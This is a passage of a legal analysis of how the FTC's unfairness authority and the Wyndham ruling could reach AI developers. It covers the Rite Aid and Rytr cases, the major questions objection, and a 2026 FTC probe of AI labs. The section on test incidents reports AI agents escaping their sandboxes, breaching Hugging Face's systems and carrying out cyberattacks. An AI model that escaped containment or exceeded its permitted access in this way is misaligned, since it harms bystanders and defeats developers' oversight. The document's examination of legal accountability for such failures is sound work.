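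*Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (Selbst and Barocas, 2023) developed the programme into a plan for regulating discriminatory AI. (Selbst was also one of Raji's co-authors, so the two sources are not independent.) Selbst and Barocas write that the FTC has built something like judge-made law in data security by publishing guidance that shows good practice and consent orders that show bad practice, and they propose doing the same for AI. One advantage is that the FTC can pursue companies that sell a biased tool as well as those that use it, whereas employment discrimination law reaches employers but not the vendors of hiring tests. The Third Circuit's doubts about consent orders weaken this plan too.

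### Which injuries count

Physical and financial injuries are the easiest to fit under the FTC's 1980 letter. The letter plainly covers the harm if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine or an AI agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster.

Psychological injury is a harder case because, under the letter, emotional harm ordinarily does not count. Hirsch reports that Beales agrees with the letter, while the scholar Mark MacCarthy would include emotional harm and harm to dignity if a reasonable person would consider the harm genuine. This dispute matters more for chatbots than it did for hotels. If a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions and the user then attempts suicide, the FTC can point to a physical injury. But if the only result is months of distress, the agency would have to persuade a court to go further than its own letter ordinarily does.

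Selbst and Barocas would go further and count damage to the "social standing of a group of consumers overall" as substantial injury, according to The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024). One of their examples is a phone whose facial recognition works worse for some demographic groups. Being unable to unlock a phone is a small but concrete harm, and small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Damage to a group's social standing is much further from what the 1980 letter describes, and many judges would probably refuse to count it on its own.

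Section 5 is also harder to apply to harm that has not happened yet. The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act early, but in *Wyndham* hackers had already broken in three times, and a developer releasing a new model may have no such record. The 1984 tractor decision suggests that a very small risk can be enough if the injury is grave and the precaution cheap, but people had already been hurt in that case too. Neither case closely resembles a forecast that some future model might help a terrorist build a weapon. LawAI accepts that Section 5 has traditionally protected consumers, and repeats other commentators' description of it as an "awkward tool" for such risks.

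The FTC has sometimes claimed more power than the statute gives it. In a 2021 post on its business blog, it told companies that an AI model is unfair if it causes "more harm than good". LawAI doubts that a court would accept this test, with good reason, since § 45(n) also requires that the injury be substantial and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

### Whether people could have avoided the harm

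Some people harmed by AI products could not have protected themselves. A person rejected by a lender's model or deceived by a fraudster using a cloned voice never chose the AI product and could not have shopped for a safer one. Hirsch makes a similar point about big data, arguing that few people know which companies hold their data and fewer understand what those companies infer from it. The FTC's case is stronger for these people than it was for Wyndham's hotel guests, who at least chose where to stay.

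Harm to a product's own users is harder to call unavoidable, because an AI developer can say that it warned them about mistakes and that they could have checked an answer before acting on it. That defence is decent for an adult who asks for a recipe, but much weaker for a child or someone in a mental health crisis, and weaker still if the developer advertised the product as safe. In *Wyndham*, the misleading privacy policy made it plausible that customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and the court did not decide what would happen without such a policy.

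### Weighing a general-purpose model's benefits

A hotel's missing firewall benefited only the company, which saved money. An AI model may help millions of people with work, study and health, but the same abilities may also help criminals. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms then depends on which practice the FTC identifies as unfair.

A hypothetical chatbot is worth $2 billion a year to its users, but fraudsters also use it to steal $60 million. If the practice being judged is selling the chatbot at all, the benefits easily outweigh the harm. But a filter might stop $40 million of the fraud while costing users $15 million a year in higher prices and wrongly refused requests. If the practice is selling the chatbot without that filter, the company fails the test, because leaving it out causes $40 million of harm and saves consumers $15 million. If the filter cost users $50 million by blocking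 too many legitimate requests, the company could lawfully leave it out.

*Wyndham* supports weighing the harms and benefits of a specific practice rather than those of a whole product. The court weighed the harm from weak security against the cost to consumers of stronger security, not against the overall benefits of hotels. The Regulatory Review reports a similar argument from Selbst and Barocas, who think the FTC could win by showing that a product's overall benefits do not excuse the harm from one discriminatory feature.

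The cost of a safeguard is harder to estimate for AI than for a hotel network. A strong password costs almost nothing and does not make a booking system worse. Musser and colleagues explain that removing a weakness from an AI model may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and that some weaknesses may have no complete fix. A developer that omits an expensive, partial defence therefore has a much better argument than Wyndham had for omitting firewalls. The FTC would have its strongest case against developers that omitted an inexpensive safeguard their competitors already use.

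There is still little guidance on any of the three conditions. In *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), Gillis and colleagues tried to apply the law on unfair and deceptive practices to lending algorithms. They found it unclear what counts as a substantial injury, how to tell whether a borrower could have avoided discrimination, and how to weigh a lender's benefits against the discrimination.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

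The FTC applied the unfairness theory to AI in December 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. Between 2012 and 2020, cameras in some of the chain's stores compared shoppers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to apparent matches, many of which were wrong. According to the FTC, employees followed innocent customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and false alerts were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one five-day period, a single person's picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country.

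The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid resembles its complaint against Wyndham. It alleges that Rite Aid neglected ordinary precautions: testing the system's accuracy before using it, keeping poor-quality photographs out of the database, training staff and tracking the rate of false matches. The conditions in § 45(n) were comparatively easy to meet because the FTC could describe specific people whom staff had wrongly confronted, and shoppers could hardly avoid a system the company had not told them about.

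Rite Aid settled, agreeing not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) groups the case with others in which the FTC ordered companies to delete models after collecting data deceptively, but the main charge against Rite Aid was unfair use of the technology. The case is limited as precedent because no judge ruled on the FTC's theory, and because Rite Aid used an AI system on its own customers, whereas an AI developer usually supplies a model that others use.

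### Rytr and the tool that wrote reviews

In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. One of the assistant's options generated customer reviews from a few typed words, adding details that the subscriber had not provided. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, and a few of them tens of thousands. The final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

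The commissioners split three to two. The majority reasoned that a tool that invents a customer's experiences has almost no honest use, and that fake reviews mislead shoppers and take business from honest sellers. The dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, replied that the FTC had not identified any false review that a subscriber had published. They argued that an honest customer might use the tool for a first draft and correct the details, and warned that punishing a toolmaker because someone might misuse its product would discourage people from building useful AI.

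Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers and that the order burdened AI innovation without good reason.

The objection about injury is stronger than the one about innovation. *Wyndham* allows liability for what third parties foreseeably do, but in that case the FTC alleged that cardholders had already been defrauded. Against Rytr, it had a large number of generated reviews and inferred that they were posted as fake reviews. The inference was reasonable, since few people have tens of thousands of genuine experiences to describe, but the agency could have looked for published examples. The objection about innovation is partly a matter of policy.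 Section 45(n) requires the FTC to weigh a product's benefits but gives AI no special protection.

The FTC made the reversal, not a court, so later commissioners could return to the 2024 view. An AI developer would cite the reversal in its defence, and it is also consistent with the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC could point to people the technology had already harmed.

### The major questions objection

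Opponents also argue that power over AI is too important for the FTC to find in a general statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency decide matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), a case about power plant emissions. TechFreedom's *Comments Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), a submission from an advocacy group, argued that Section 5's broad language "provides no clear statement" allowing the FTC to remake the country's approach to data. TechFreedom was opposing general rules on data, but Musser and colleagues thought the reasoning in *West Virginia* might also apply to enforcement actions where no rule exists, which is how the FTC would proceed against an AI product.

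Wyndham raised a form of this objection in the motion to dismiss that Judge Salas denied in April 2014, and again on appeal. It relied on *Brown & Williamson*, a tobacco case that the Supreme Court later treated as a foundation of the major questions doctrine. On appeal, it also argued that data security was too important a question for courts to defer to the FTC. The Third Circuit rejected the comparison with tobacco, but it ruled seven years before *West Virginia*, and a court today might require clearer authorization from Congress.

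This objection has good replies. The FTC has policed unfair practices across most of the economy since 1938, so a case about an AI product applies an old power to a new product. A lawsuit against one company also decides much less than a rule for a whole industry. Hirsch adds that big data raises neither of the problems that defeated the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco: a conflict with other laws and the agency's past denials of authority. The same is largely true of AI, because the FTC has repeatedly said that Section 5 applies to it, and in the Rytr reversal the agency faulted one complaint without giving up authority over AI tools.

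These replies work better for some cases than for others. The doctrine should be a minor obstacle if the FTC sues over a chatbot that has injured identifiable users. It would be a serious obstacle if the agency used a series of settlements to decide which advanced models developers may release, because a court could fairly see that as licensing an industry without permission from Congress. LawAI, which describes such a programme, itself says that full federal oversight of advanced AI would probably need substantial new legislation.

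## Applying the ruling to safety failures at AI developers

In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of AI companies including Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

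On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, which it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and called for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

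An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the subpoenas concern potential consumer protection violations, meaning unfair or deceptive practices. The agency has not said publicly which it suspects, but its request for marketing materials and privacy policies suggests that it is at least considering deception. The FTC brought both unfairness and deception claims against Wyndham.

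Neither company responded to a request for comment for *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Anthropic has since said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. In the filing for its stock market listing, it also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

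Neither Curi nor Walker mentions *Wyndham*, and the FTC does not have to state a legal theory while it is investigating. Applying the ruling to these companies therefore requires relying on the opinion and the public facts.

### What happened in the tests

The incidents involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The models had then compromised part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which its agents left test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

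In late September, Axios reported that the two companies and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some not yet public. A count that large probably includes many trivial events. Walker reports that the FTC was already investigating before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach did not prompt the investigation.

### Where the parallel with the hotels holds

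A sandbox serves roughly the same purpose as the firewalls that Wyndham allegedly lacked, which is to stop a problem in one system from spreading to others. If a developer tested a model with strong hacking skills and left out a basic barrier, the FTC could describe the omission much as it described the missing firewalls. The agency would need evidence of that omission, because a model's escape, like a hotel's data breach, does not by itself prove that the security was unreasonable.

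Foreseeability should be easier to show than it was in Wyndham. A developer builds a sandbox because it thinks a model might cause harm outside one. It would have trouble arguing that nobody could have predicted an escape, although it could argue that the particular route was a surprise.

The FTC's case is also stronger because the intruder was the company's own system. Unlike Wyndham, a developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems has no outside criminal to blame, since the developer chose the model, set the task and built the barrier.

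Repeated safety failures matter here, as repeated breaches did for the hotels, but only if the failures are similar. Wyndham's intruders used an administrator account each time, so the first attack pointed to the weakness behind the next two. Three escapes from containment through the same gap would be strong evidence of carelessness, but three through unrelated, previously unknown flaws might only show that containment is hard.

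### Where it strains

Some lawyers doubt that consumer protection law applies to these incidents. In August, MLex (2026), a legal news service, interviewed several of them about similar state laws. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, called it a "stretch" to apply such laws to a noncommercial internal test that did not directly affect consumers. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument but that "a wise judge would not accept it".

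Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology disagreed, calling the state laws flexible and promising. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a Georgetown law professor, said the laws are most flexible when used by state attorneys general, who can challenge broad misconduct without tying it to a specific consumer.

The point about internal tests is the weaker of the two in Raul's objection. Wyndham's computer network was not a product on sale either. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and a company that tests a model it hopes to sell is doing commercial work, even if that version never reaches a customer.

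His point about consumers is much harder to answer. Section 45(n) requires actual or likely substantial injury to consumers. It does not require them to be the defendant's own customers, so the users of a platform that an agent attacks could qualify. But Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, said that the agent had read no datasets, models or other user records. The known harm was mainly the time the company spent investigating and repairing the damage. The FTC does sometimes protect businesses. For example, it sued Air AI over claims that allegedly cost small firms millions of dollars. But those firms had bought something from Air AI, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander.

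The FTC would therefore probably have to rely on the words "likely to cause". It could argue that an agent able to enter one company's systems might next enter a hospital's or a bank's. Reynolds's account makes likely harm harder to show than it was for the hotels. People who steal card numbers nearly always mean to use them, so fraud was the natural result of Wyndham's breaches. But Reynolds said the agent had not sought money or private information, as a human attacker might. An agent trying to complete a test may do consumers no harm or, by accident, a great deal.

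Under the cost-benefit test, whether a developer must isolate its test machines can depend on the fraction of escapes that harm consumers, and nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 risky tests a year and one in 500 ends in an escape, which makes two escapes a year. If one escape in twenty costs consumers $30 million and the rest cost them nothing, the expected harm is $3 million a year. Isolated machines would prevent 90% of that, or $2.7 million, and add $2 million a year to customers' bills, so going without them fails the test. But if only one escape in fifty harms consumers, isolation prevents just $1.08 million of harm a year, and the developer can lawfully do without it.

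The FTC's present leaders also adopted a demanding standard when they set aside the Rytr order, partly for lack of likely injury. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, added that the complaint had ignored the "obvious countervailing benefits" of AI. Mufarrige heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Although the speech gave personal views, a developer's lawyers would quote it. They could add that testing for dangerous abilities is also beneficial because it reveals problems before release. The FTC's best reply is to challenge only the missing barrier, not the testing.

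### Promises about safety

A deception claim would avoid some of these difficulties, because the FTC would not have to prove substantial injury. Dong suggested that a state could compare OpenAI's public statements about its safety practices, including blog posts, with what the company does. OpenAI's emphasis on safety could count as part of its message to customers, even though false-advertising cases usually concern conventional advertisements.

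The FTC would still have to show that the promises were material to customers. Mufarrige argued that privacy is often a secondary feature of a product, so statements about it may not influence purchases, though some companies advertise it as a core attribute. The same reasoning could apply to safety. A promise that a chatbot is safe for children plainly matters to parents, but subscribers may not choose a chatbot because of how its maker contains unreleased models.

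The two claims would also protect different people. Wyndham's guests could both read the misleading privacy policy and lose money in the breach. After a sandbox escape, the developer's customers may have been misled but not hurt, while the people at risk may never have read its promises. The court's reasoning that Wyndham attracted customers with a promise and then exposed them to injury would therefore not transfer well. But bystanders have no practical way to avoid the harm, so the FTC would not need a broken promise to prove that the injury was not reasonably avoidable.

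### State investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general acted on the Hugging Face breach before the FTC confirmed its own investigation. In August fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents, saying the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Later that month one of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safety measures.

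The next day a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". Of these actions, that suit is closest to the theory in *Wyndham*, though a private group brought it, not the FTC. In October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That is a more conventional consumer case, about a product that people use.

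States may have an easier route than the FTC. Wilf-Townsend pointed to a catch-all clause in Alabama's law that covers any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practice in trade. That clause does not itself contain the cost-benefit test in § 45(n). Wilf-Townsend still thought it would be a mistake to treat such laws as a reason not to write AI-specific ones.

### What could have warned a developer

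The FTC's 2007 guidebook and its complaints against other companies helped warn Wyndham that it might be liable. Neither has an obvious counterpart for AI containment.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, listed actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all for misrepresenting what their products could do. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as about 98% accurate, when its own tests on non-academic writing had found 53%. These cases offer developers guidance on honest advertising but not on safety measures such as building a sandbox. The Rite Aid complaint is more relevant to safety because it treated the careless use of AI as unfair, but it concerned shoppers in the company's own stores.

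Older data security complaints might be more useful. If an agent escaped because the developer had left default passwords in place or failed to limit internet access, the complaint against CardSystems would have been a fairly good warning. It would have been almost no help if the agent had found a flaw that no security expert knew about.

The FTC's newest statement on AI does not fill the gap. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws make developers alter their models' outputs. The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, by a vote of 2–0, and took comments until 31 July. *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists no later step.

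The FTC's proposed policy statement rests on a theory of deception. A company that steers its model towards undisclosed ideological aims may be misleading users who expect accurate answers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that this extends deception from claims about a product to the design of the model itself. But the FTC's announcement mentions unfairness only when quoting the statute and does not discuss containment.

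BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding kind of agency guidance. That would matter little under *Wyndham*, because the 2007 guidebook was not binding either. The bigger problem is the proposal's subject, although the proposal does affirm, as Sayyed notes, that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, which gives developers some general warning.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. It advises organisations to identify and measure the risks of their systems and to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The advice is sensible but very general, and NIST does not enforce Section 5.

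A developer's own safety policy may be the best evidence against it. If a company has written that models with strong hacking skills need strict isolation, and then tests such a model without isolating it, the company can hardly claim to be surprised if a court finds the test careless. Such a policy proves that the company knew of the danger, but not that it knew the law might apply. Treating these policies as notice could encourage companies to write vaguer ones.

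*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that leading AI companies signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September. Walker found its terms similar to what the companies were already doing. That similarity would make it harder for them to argue that those precautions cost too much.

The amount of warning has grown quickly:

| When the incident happened | Warning the developer had by then |
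|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 | Section 45(n), the data security complaints, NIST's framework and its own safety policy |
| Between the disclosure and October 2026 | All of these, plus a public example of agents escaping a test and breaking into another company |
| After early October 2026 | All of these, plus a federal demand that AI companies report and fix incidents immediately |

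The October demand came from President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs. The demand concerns what a company does after an incident, so it is more relevant to slow reporting than to weak containment.

A developer with one incident, early in 2026, could reasonably argue that it lacked fair notice. By a third similar incident, that defence would be nearly as weak as Wyndham's was after its second breach. A competitor's incident is weaker evidence of notice than the company's own, but the Third Circuit expected Wyndham to learn from complaints against other businesses, and reports of the Hugging Face breach were far easier to find than an FTC complaint was in 2008.

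Wyndham conceded that it had notice that the law covers its kind of conduct, but an AI developer could also contest that point. It could argue that nobody had told it that Section 5 applies to internal tests, and cite Raul's doubts as evidence that informed lawyers disagree. This is a serious argument for a first case. But disagreement among lawyers does not by itself defeat notice, since due process allows some uncertainty about what civil laws cover, and § 45(n) is no vaguer for AI than it was for hotels. The developer could also argue in detail that its precautions passed the cost-benefit test, an argument Wyndham barely attempted.

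### What the FTC could obtain

If the FTC won, its main remedy would be an order controlling how the developer works. Curi reports that Ferguson has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The Eleventh Circuit would probably find an order in those words too vague, as it found the order against LabMD.

An enforceable order would have to specify what the developer must do. It could require the developer to run hacking tests only on machines without internet access, keep complete logs and report any escape to the FTC within a fixed number of days. Wyndham's settlement could use the payment card industry's detailed standard, but no equally established standard exists for AI containment. The FTC might instead make the developer's own written policy binding and have an outside assessor check compliance. The parties would also need a way to revise the order's terms,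 since specific requirements go out of date and an order can last twenty years.

Monetary relief is harder for the FTC to obtain. For about forty years, it obtained most refunds for fraud victims under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section does not authorise monetary relief. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, the FTC accepted the decision as correct and repeated that Congress could restore the power.

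The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower route, by first winning an order in its own in-house proceedings and then suing, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A false promise about safety might meet that standard, but careless testing rarely would.

The FTC ordinarily cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. Such penalties usually require a breach of an existing order or of a specific rule or statute. The FTC's $2.5 billion recovery from Amazon, for instance, came under a law on online subscriptions, and no comparable federal law covers AI containment. The main effect of an order against an AI developer would therefore be to expose it to civil penalties if it later violated the order.

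The limits on refunds would make little difference in a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which consumers apparently lost nothing. They would matter if the FTC proved that a developer had used false claims about safety to sell subscriptions. The agency could bring such a case jointly with a state whose own law allows refunds or penalties, as it did with Maryland against the car dealer Lindsay Automotive Group. More than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds in that case, and Maryland will administer both the refunds and a civil penalty.
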